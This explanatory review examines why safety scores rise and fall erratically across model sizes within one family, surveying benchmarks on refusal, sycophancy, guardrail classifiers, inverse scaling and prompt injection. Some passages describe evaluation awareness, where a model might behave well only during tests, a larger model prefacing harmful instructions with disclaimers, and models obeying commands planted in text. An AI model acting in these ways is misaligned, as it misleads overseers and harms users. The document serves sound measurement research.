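# Why safety behaviours vary erratically across model sizes within one family

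## Model families, safety scores and the competing explanations

Developers usually release large language models in families, which are groups of models that share a name and generation and differ mainly in size. Safety does not always change steadily from the smallest model to the largest. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) gave harmful prompts to Google's Gemma 3 family and found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 4 billion and 15.6% at 12 billion, then fell to 14.5% at 27 billion. The last figure is somewhat uncertain, because a comparison of judges elsewhere in the paper lists the 27-billion model as 13.5% safe, not 85.5%. Researchers call a curve non-monotonic if it changes direction at least once as size grows, and use the term inverse scaling when a score gets worse with size.

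Irregular curves matter because people use small models, which are cheap to train and test, to predict how large ones will behave. A straight line through the two smallest Gemma 3 models predicts 15.0% at 12 billion parameters, close to the measured rate, but 27.0% at 27 billion, almost twice the measured rate. Plotting the line against the logarithm of size, as is common in this field, gives predictions of about 10.5% and 11.9%, both too low.

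Some quantities extrapolate well. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, developers can forecast a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) before they train it, but the same method can miss individual capabilities that appear abruptly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag harmful content. Laws fitted on the smallest models of a family predicted the probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This result concerns the probe's error and doesn't show whether the model itself will refuse a harmful request.

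### How a model acquires its behaviour

A model's size is the number of parameters, or weights, in its neural network. These are adjustable numbers that training sets in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the pretrained model is good at continuing text like its training data but not at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and most safety training happens during this stage.

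Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts, including some refusals. Preference optimisation follows. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The developer then trains the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the comparisons as noisy, partial observations of what people want, so the reward model is itself an estimate. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

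Distillation is especially relevant to model families because the developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In the on-policy variant, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among the core methods of post-training, the small model generates its own answers and the large model corrects them.

The training recipe is the data, methods and settings used in all these steps. A developer need not use the same recipe for a whole family. It may distil the small models and train the largest on human comparisons, or put more safety work into the model it expects most people to use. Outsiders often cannot tell which recipe each model received. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of open models, found no general correlation between size and safety. It also could not attribute the differences it found to the models' design,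 because safety data, training methods and effort were not comparable across models.

Two models of the same size and recipe still differ because training involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called a random seed. In the training runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the random choices were the starting weights and the order of the data, each with its own seed. Test scores also vary between checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the variation across the final checkpoints as a measure of noise, because repeating a large run with new seeds costs too much.

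In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact (the particular set of weights tested) from the procedure that produced it. Conclusions about the procedure require testing several artifacts, so they trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Variation between such runs may matter particularly for safety because of underspecification, where many models fit the training data and get similar test scores but behave differently elsewhere.

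### How a safety rate comes about

To measure refusals, a tester sends a model a set of prompts and passes each answer to a judge, which may be a person, a simple keyword rule or another language model. The judge scores each answer 1 or 0, and the rate is the average score. A refusal rate counts only refusals as 1, while the safety rate in *SSP-Bench* also counts answers that engage with a harmful prompt but stay harmless, so a model can score higher on safety than on refusal.

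An attack success rate, by contrast, is higher for a less safe model, because it records how often attempts to draw out harmful behaviour work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the denominator is normally the number of harmful goals, not the number of attacks. One tester may allow a single attempt per goal, while another allows hundreds and counts the goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. If the prompt for each goal works 1% of the time, the same model would score about 1% with one attempt per goal and about 98% with 392, since the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392.

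Even under a fixed rule, the rate has a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p over n independent prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n). The *SSP-Bench* safety set has 1,768 prompts, so an unsafe rate near 15% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has one of about 1.2 points. The rise in Gemma 3 from 1 to 12 billion parameters is far too large to be due to chance. The 1.1-point drop from 12 to 27 billion, which alone makes the curve non-monotonic, is well within the margin of error.

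*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides this random error into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from a model's answers varying when it is asked the same question again, and data noise comes from which questions the tester happened to pick. Repeating the same questions reduces only prediction noise, while adding new ones reduces both. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third and collecting four cuts it by half, but repetition can never remove more than two thirds. A tester can also compare two models question by question, which removes much of the noise they share. Wang found that prediction noise is typically the larger part after this pairing, so averaging over repeated answers is worthwhile.

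More prompts do not cure a judge that errs differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

where the hit rate is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. They give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers exactly half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from one system, that system's measured rate is 60%. If the corresponding figures for the other are 76% and 16%, it measures 46%. A gap of 14 points appears between two equally safe systems, and a million prompts would only make it more precise. Sizes within a family could plausibly trigger this problem, for instance if larger models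 wrap their answers in longer caveats that a judge misreads.

### Four parts of one score

For a model of size s, the measured score can be written as a sum:

Y(s) = A(s) + R(s) + U(s) + E(s)

A is the effect of size, meaning the average score that models of that size would get under a common reference recipe. R is the shift due to the recipe the developer actually used at that size. U is the luck of the particular training run, meaning the gap between this model's score and the average for many models trained the same way. E is measurement noise, including the judge's errors.

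If a tester had unlimited prompts and a perfect judge, and the four Gemma 3 rates came out exactly as reported, E would be zero. One analyst could say that unsafe answers grow smoothly with size, at 6, 9, 12 and 15%, and attribute the remaining +0.2, −0.4, +3.6 and −0.5 points to recipe and luck. Another could say that size has no effect, set A at 11.2% throughout, and attribute −5.0, −2.6, +4.4 and +3.3 points to recipe and luck. Both accounts fit the data perfectly. Each analyst could also divide the remainders between recipe and luck in any proportion, because the family has only one model at each size. Extra prompts make the four measurements more exact, but they don't add measurements, and there are twelve unknowns.

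An analyst can narrow the choice by assuming, for example, that size effects are smooth or that chance differences between training runs are small. Assuming smoothness is risky here because it rules out a real bend in the effect of size, which is the point in dispute. The assumption about chance can be tested, but only by repeating the training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such repeats as the control condition for interpreting any measured effect, and in its own small fine-tuning runs the variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling. Only the developer can repeat the training for most released models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that alternative seeds and pretraining checkpoints are unavailable for most models, and names the open Pythia and OLMo 2 models among the exceptions.

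The sum is a simplification because size and recipe can interact. For example, an amount of safety data that makes a large model cautious might leave a small one unchanged, or make it refuse everything. The effect of size would then depend on the recipe. "The same recipe" is also ambiguous. Developers commonly retune settings such as the learning rate for each size, so the recipe could mean either the settings or the method of choosing them. This matters in practice because Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the search for good settings added about as much variance as the starting weights did.

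They also warn that the variances from different sources do not simply add up. For example, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of the loss across five small models per condition was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five models give only a rough estimate, but an experimenter who varies only one of the two may already see most of the run-to-run variation.

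### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell the four parts apart because they respond differently to intervention. The table lists what should happen to an irregularity, such as a middle-sized model that is less safe than both the next size down and the next size up.

| Explanation | Check | What should happen to the irregularity |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Use more prompts, more answers per prompt and other judges | It shrinks towards nothing |
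| Luck of the training run | Train the same size again with the same recipe and new seeds | It changes from run to run and fades in the average |
| Recipe | Train every size with one recipe, or exchange recipes between sizes | It follows the recipe, and may change between generations |
| Size | All of the above | It survives, at about the same size |

None of these checks is decisive if it is only partly carried out. If a dip disappears under a second judge, the first judge may have been wrong, or the second may fail to detect the harm in question. One retraining that reproduces the dip is weak evidence against chance, because two low-scoring runs in a row are not rare when scores vary widely between runs. The explanations can also all be true at once. For example, a larger recipe effect and noise could obscure a modest size effect.

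Comparing generations is the easiest check on the recipe because it requires no training, and the order of model sizes does sometimes reverse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71 on the paper's scale), but in generation 3.0 Pro was slightly less so (1.46 against 1.53). *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attack success rose by 14.7 percentage points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, then fell by 21.3 points in Gemma 4. The paper lists a changed preference-training recipe among several explanations that its data cannot rule out.

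If size alone determined safety scores, there would be no reversal like the one in Gemini. A change in training recipe is the obvious candidate, but a new generation also means a new training run at every size, often with a new architecture and new pretraining data. With only one model per size in each generation, researchers can't separate the effect of the recipe from chance variation between runs; they would need to repeat the training to do so.

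## Surveys of released models

Most reports of irregular safety behaviour come from outside testers who give every size in a family the same prompts and compare the scores. Deniz and colleagues tested 24 models this way. Five models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, from 4 to 122 billion parameters, answered 0.9% to 1.4% of the harmful prompts unsafely, with no clear trend by size. Meta's Llama 3.3, which exists only at 70 billion parameters, had the highest unsafe rate of the 24, at 48.3%. The rate was about 15% lower for an 8-billion-parameter model from an earlier Llama 3 release, but it did not keep falling at 3 and 1 billion.

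### Gemma 3 and Gemini

How Gemma 3's rate of unsafe answers changes with model size depends on the kind of harm. On prompts about violence, the rate rose at every step, from 6.5% at 1 billion parameters to 9.5%, 16.0% and then 18.2% at 27 billion. On illegal activity, the rates at the same sizes were 6.9%, 6.9%, 15.1% and 11.0%. The small overall dip at 27 billion, which is within sampling error, therefore averages categories that moved in different directions.

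Results on a privacy test in the same survey rise and fall more sharply with model size. Deniz and colleagues inserted invented personal details into legal and medical documents and wrote 5,000 prompts to extract them. The models withheld the details on 29.8% of prompts at 1 billion parameters, 23.9% at 4 billion, 37.5% at 12 billion and 25.4% at 27 billion. The 12-billion-parameter model protected personal data best, although it was the worst of the four on harmful requests. A faulty judge is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the scores came from matching text strings and rescoring the answers with a language model gave the same pattern.

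The researchers read answers to harmful prompts and found that the 27-billion-parameter model would add an ethical preface, then supply the harmful content in full. When asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down so that they accept blame for someone else's error, it gave a strong disclaimer followed by steps and scripts. The 1-billion-parameter model refused. The larger model was also more willing to answer harmless questions that merely sound risky (99.7% versus 96.3%), so part of its lower safety score may come from refusing less in general. The safety gap also depends on the prompts used. It shrinks from 8.3 points to 1.1 on aiXamine, an older benchmark with fixed prompts, largely because most models score near the top.

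The evidence on Google's Gemini models is weaker. For *The Granularity Gap*, Patrick Keough collected 8,830 answers from eight Gemini variants to 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement. Each prompt came with no extra instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, or with a longer reasoning procedure. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic), the larger Pro model scored 0.23 points worse than Flash in generation 2.5 and 0.07 points better in generation 3.0. Both gaps are small compared with the effect of the short instruction, which lowered the average score across all variants from 2.21 to 1.16.

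The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and had the best score. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average, so the Gemini judge does not seem lenient overall. A slight preference for its own answers could still produce a gap of 0.07, but could not easily explain the earlier gap, in which Pro did worse.

### Small classifiers that beat larger ones

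Some safety models are classifiers that developers place in front of an assistant to block harmful requests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of these classifiers on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified 59.9% of prompts correctly at 1 billion parameters and 48.4% at 8 billion. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% at 2 billion and 54.7% at 9 billion. Young describes both results as inverse scaling.

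In Llama Guard, most of the accuracy gap comes from how often each model flags prompts. The 1-billion-parameter version flagged 57.6% of harmful prompts but also 35.9% of harmless ones, while the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 21.8% and 2.7%. Nearly two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so a model that flags more prompts of both kinds scores higher. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, the accuracies become 60.9% and 59.6%.

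ShieldGemma's gap holds up better after this correction, at 69.6% against 64.1%. However, the 2-billion-parameter version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates, and Young did not test the 9-billion-parameter version with them. On 145 prompts written for the study, the larger model scored slightly higher, at 29.7% against 27.6%.

### The dispute over evaluation awareness

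Researchers disagree most directly about the effect of size on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows with size as a power law, regularly enough to forecast it in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes in one family and found no such law.

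Both used nearly the same method. They took 203 pairs of example prompts, each with one prompt marked as a test and one as real use, and recorded the model's internal activity at every layer. The difference between the average activity on test prompts and on real-use prompts gives a direction, which serves as a probe. They applied the probe to 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and measured how well it separated tests from real use.

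Both studies report the AUROC at each model's best layer. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Best probe (AUROC) | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
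|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

In Qwen 2.5, the probe score peaks at 3 billion parameters and is lowest at 7 billion. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC in this range has a standard error of about 0.025, so the drop from 3 to 7 billion is about three standard errors of the difference, and the rise from 7 to 14 billion is a little under two. In Gemma 2, the score falls with each increase in model size. Manek also tested two Llama 3.2 models. The 1-billion version had the highest probe score of all the models (0.873), and the 3-billion version scored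 0.694.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because their main analyses have no models in common. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but name only ten outside Qwen: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3, and one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They also tested Qwen 2.5 but moved those results to an appendix, where they report that its awareness does not rise with size, which agrees with Manek. Both studies also find that the best layer in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the second of its 64.

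The dispute is therefore largely about whether Qwen belongs in the sample. Chaudhary and colleagues left it out because its signal appeared in unusual layers and because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. Manek objects that the earlier evidence concerned mathematics benchmarks. To test for memorisation, Manek gave each model the first 60% of 50 questions from the awareness dataset and compared its continuations with the real endings. There was little overlap in any family, and Qwen did not stand out. All the models also found the awareness questions harder to predict than similar questions, the opposite of what memorisation would cause. Models may still have learned about AI testing from general text, but that applies to every family. Dropping a family partly because its pattern is odd makes the remaining trend look smoother than it is. Chaudhary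 and colleagues kept the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, even though it departed from its family's pattern.

A difference in scoring may also matter. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as strongly as one at 0.8. Manek took the highest AUROC across layers, which would miss a strong backwards probe. Manek cautions that the sign of the probe has no fixed meaning, so measuring distance from 0.5 is safer. Rescoring the Gemma 2 models by that distance would show whether their decline is real.

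The probe also measures something different from behaviour, because it detects information that is present in the network whether or not the model uses it. Among the Qwen models, the 3-billion-parameter version had the best probe score but the lowest accuracy when asked, while the 7-billion version had the worst probe score but the second-highest accuracy. Whether the 7-billion model marks a dip or a high point therefore depends on the measure.

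### Surveys that find a trend

Other surveys find a steadier relation with size, though mostly across families. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. A judge model decided whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Among the 46 open-weight models, larger ones broke these principles less often (rank correlation −0.357). The correlation is modest, and Llama models still had high violation rates at 70 billion parameters. The trend does not seem to come from larger models refusing everything, since the rates of violations and of refusing harmless instructions were almost uncorrelated across the 72 models.

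Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, a summary of tests on more than 50 models, likewise reports that larger models are generally safer. The exception is attacks that hide a harmful request in a code, where larger models do worse because they are better at decoding it.

Capability can also make a model look safer. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan a robot's actions in situations with an unstated danger. For example, a model told to put down a knife while a child is nearby should plan to place it in a drawer rather than on the table. A formal checker, rather than a judge model, determined whether each plan worked and whether it was dangerous.

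Across 18 open models from 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans rose by 26.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, rose by only 4.5 points. From Llama 3.2 at 3 billion to Llama 3.1 at 405 billion, workable plans went from 0.5% to 52.5%, while danger avoidance went from 41.4% to 52.0%. The share of tasks completed safely is close to the product of these two rates:

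safe completion ≈ workable plans × danger avoidance

Safe completion rose by 12.0 points per tenfold increase in model size, mainly because large models finish more tasks. A tester who reported only safe completion would see safety improve steadily and could easily mistake better planning for greater caution.

In the clearest trend within a single family, larger models were tricked more often by dark patterns, website designs that trick visitors into unwanted purchases or disclosures. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, had models carry out tasks on websites that contained these designs. They chose Qwen2.5-VL, a family that also processes images, because Alibaba pretrained its four sizes on the same data. From 3 to 72 billion parameters, the share of tasks in which the trick worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%, and the share in which the model reached the user's goal rose from 11.7%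 to 38.6%.

Part of the small model's apparent resistance may be incompetence. Its two rates add up to 50.2%, so in at least 49.8% of tasks it neither reached the goal nor fell for the trick. A model that struggles to navigate a website has fewer chances to be deceived. The 72-billion-parameter model's rates add up to more than 100% because an agent can complete the purchase and also take the unwanted extra.

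### Family or size

Some surveys conclude that the developer matters more than the number of parameters. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, ran 6,300 conversations with seven older models and found clear differences between families but no apparent trend with size. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran a much larger audit of 21 open models on four benchmarks. They argue that refusal and harmful compliance stay stable within a family across generations and sizes, probably because of post-training.

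Their own figures give this claim mixed support. The comparison across generations uses models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it barely tests size. Even at these similar sizes, the share of harmless prompts refused on ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark, rose from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 17.1% in Llama 3, then fell to 8.6% in Llama 3.1. The differences between the Llama and Qwen families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

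Where the audit does include several sizes, the change in harmful compliance with size differs between families. On OR-Bench, another of the four benchmarks, harmful compliance fell from 29.7% in DeepSeek-R1 at 7 billion parameters to 15.7% at 32 billion. It rose from 0.5% in Llama 3.1 at 8 billion to 4.4% in Llama 3.3 at 70 billion, and stayed near zero in Qwen 2.5 at 7, 32 and 72 billion. These rates depend on the judge, because the audit's two judges agreed only weakly about harmful compliance (correlation 0.356).

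Nakao and Takemoto draw the opposite conclusion from a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates general trends and a separate shift for each family. With size (on a logarithmic scale) and release date measured in standard deviations, their estimate for 45 open models is

violation rate (%) = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × release date + family shift + remainder

With size and date in the equation, the estimated variance of the family shifts was zero, so knowing a model's family added nothing. This suggests that families differ mainly because some contain newer or larger models. The researchers call this finding suggestive because the analysis included only four families.

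The survey's regression results also call for caution because release date is partly confounded with model family. The Llama models come from the 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series of 2024, whereas the Qwen and Gemma models include releases up to 2026, so an effect of what Meta did differently can appear as an effect of date. The regression also assumes the same slope for size in every family, so it would miss the pattern in the refusal audit, where larger models did better in one family and worse in another.

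The remainder is also large, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a middle-sized model can easily do worse than both its neighbours while the overall trend holds. Recipe and size may also interact. In the same survey, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 had a higher violation rate than the ordinary model at 4 billion parameters and a lower one at 27 billion.

The two conclusions are therefore compatible, because size and date can predict the average over many models even when families respond to size in different ways. That average is a poor guide to how the 12-billion-parameter model in a particular family will behave.

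### One model at each size

When there is only one model at each size, scores that rise and fall across sizes are weak evidence of anything. If size had no effect and the scores fell in random order, the pattern would be non-monotonic in two-thirds of families with three models and eleven-twelfths of families with four. A family with two models can never look non-monotonic, so families with few sampled sizes tend to seem regular. In the main analysis by Chaudhary and colleagues, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes.

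Surveying more families averages out chance differences between families, including luck in training, but it does not remove differences between small and large models that are common across developers. If most developers distil their small models, for example, the effect of distillation will look like an effect of size in a regression, however many released models it includes. Surveys also miss models that developers hold back, such as Meta's 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

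## Benchmark studies of inverse and U-shaped scaling

Some reversals are probably real effects of size. The best evidence comes from benchmarks on which models from several developers got worse as they grew, since luck in one training run cannot easily produce the same decline in many families. Most of these benchmarks test reasoning or instruction-following, and only a few test safety directly, but they led researchers to an explanation of how a score can fall with size and later recover.

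### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported one of the earliest cases of inverse scaling, in a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The test has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model made a true but useless remark about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

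| Family | Parameters | True answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 175B | 37.0%, 31.9%, 23.6%, 20.4% | 14.2%, 19.3%, 19.3%, 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6B | 43.6%, 37.9%, 40.0%, 26.8% | 10.3%, 16.2%, 21.9%, 18.2% |
| UnifiedQA | 60M, 220M, 770M, 2.8B | 58.0%, 56.9%, 49.7%, 54.0% | 8.0%, 8.6%, 12.2%, 19.1% |

Lin and colleagues argue that larger models learn their training text better, including its falsehoods. GPT-3 gave fewer true answers at every step up in size. The rate of true answers rose once in each of the other two families, by 2.1 points in GPT-Neo/J and 4.3 points in UnifiedQA. With 817 questions, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the GPT-Neo/J rise is within sampling noise and the UnifiedQA rise is a little under two standard errors.

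The scoring rule explains part of the decline. It counts uninformative answers such as "no comment" as true, and much of the small models' apparent honesty came from such answers. Only 54.3% of the smallest GPT-Neo model's answers were informative. When answers must be both true and informative, the largest model beats the smallest in all three families.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Lin and colleagues tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept only those it did not consistently answer correctly, which biases the results against that model. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score fell from 0.378 to 0.316 and 0.258 as model size increased, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion parameters. That last rise is within sampling error, so the scores don't establish whether the decline reversed or continued.

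Two checks still suggest that the effect is real. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family, so the form of the questions did not cause the larger models' errors on the originals. Scores also changed little when the researchers paraphrased the original questions.

Post-training could reverse the trend. On a multiple-choice version of the test, scores rose with size among the largest models in newer families from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic had trained its models to answer as if a prompt had asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, its models got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

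### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find more such tasks and described it in *Inverse Scaling*. Contestants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, with a plot of GPT-3's scores at different model sizes. To guard against tasks that only exploited quirks of GPT-3, the organisers then ran the tasks on models that contestants could not access. These were Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher (up to 280 billion) and Chinchilla (up to 70 billion). They also used OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT, and versions of GPT-3 and the Anthropic models with extra training on human preferences.

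The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Reviewers scored them on the strength of the trend, whether it appeared in several model families, and the importance, novelty and coverage of the task. Eleven entries won third prizes, but the organisers awarded no first or second prize because none of the entries showed real-world harm convincingly enough. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so mislabelled answers cannot explain the results.

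The judging rubric ruled out prizes for curves that were flat or "very bumpy", so the winning tasks over-represent steady declines and cannot show how common jagged curves are.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four suspected causes:

- A strong prior: memorised text outweighs the instructions in the prompt.
- Unwanted imitation: the model reproduces human mistakes from its training data.
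- A distractor task: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- Misleading examples: the prompt contains correct worked examples that also happen to fit a wrong rule.

The last column of the table gives later results for PaLM, a Google family of up to 540 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model should do | Suspected cause | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its mistake | Strong prior | U-shaped |
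| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction (every pet John has is a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet) | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped |
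| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
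| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Misleading examples | Improving |

### The reply from PaLM

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models of 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. Training the largest took about five times as much computation as training any model in the contest. Performance was U-shaped on six tasks, falling and then rising as the models grew. It improved with size on one task and still got worse on four. A decline among small models is therefore a poor guide to how well much larger ones will perform.

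McKenzie and colleagues have reservations about the count because performance recovered only partly on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, where the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. Wei and colleagues also say that a U-shape does not mean a task is solved. OpenAI's later GPT-4 model answered nearly every Modus Tollens question correctly, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

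The PaLM curves also have two weaknesses as evidence about model size. All eleven come from the same four training runs, so an unusually good run at 540 billion parameters could bend several curves upwards at once. The 1-billion-parameter model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, whereas the compute that McKenzie and colleagues list for the 8-billion model implies about 770 billion. The left side of each U therefore combines an eightfold increase in parameters with a roughly nineteenfold increase in data. Both groups usually plot scores against total training compute, which suits a study of scale in general but does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

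Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen, a pattern McKenzie and colleagues call an inverted U. In the Prompt Injection task, the prompt tells the model to copy or capitalise sentences and to ignore any commands in them, and the final sentence contains a command. The smallest models did badly because they could not follow the copying pattern. Performance improved up to about 10^21 arithmetic operations of training, then worsened in every family as models began to obey the planted command. A developer who tested only small models would have seen steady progress. This result is the most safety-relevant of the contest because attackers plant commands in the same way in web pages and emails that AI systems read.

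Wei and colleagues found that the shape of a scaling curve also depends on the prompt. Adding one worked example made three of the four declining PaLM curves U-shaped and flattened the fourth. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with model size, and all four models scored close to 100% on Modus Tollens.

### How a distractor task produces a U

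Wei and colleagues speculated that U-shaped scaling occurs when a task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. For example, one NeQA question asks what a beagle is *not*, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. On this hypothesis, a very small model could not handle the question and would guess. A larger one would identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", and so choose "dog". An even larger one would account for the "not" and choose "pigeon".

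With two options, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.5(1 − d) + d·t

where d is the chance that the model can do the easier, wrong task, and t is the chance that it does the right one, given that it can do the easier one. The first term covers cases in which the model guesses and is right half the time. The second covers cases in which it knows enough to be misled but isn't. For three model sizes:

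| Model | d | t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0 | 45% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

Both skills improve at each step, yet the score falls by 27 points before it rises by 72. Rearranging the formula as 0.5 + d(t − 0.5) shows why. While t is below one half, growth in d lowers the score, because the model replaces guesses that are right half the time with answers that are usually wrong. Once t passes one half, growth in either skill raises the score.

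Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Beyond Positive Scaling* by measuring the two skills separately in GPT-3 and in a version with further training. Accuracy on the original questions, without the "not", rose roughly linearly with model size. The ability to tell a negated question from the original stayed low and then jumped at a certain size. Where that jump fell determined the shape of the curve. The family showed inverse scaling if the jump came beyond the largest model, a U-shaped curve if it came in the middle of the size range, and steady improvement if it came before the smallest model.

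The jump came earlier with stronger prompts and further training. With a plain prompt, three of the four families that Zhang and colleagues tested got worse with size, but all four improved with size when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The experiment shows the mechanism under favourable conditions, because they chose 100 questions on which larger models clearly did better without the "not". With so few questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so small bumps in the curves mean little.

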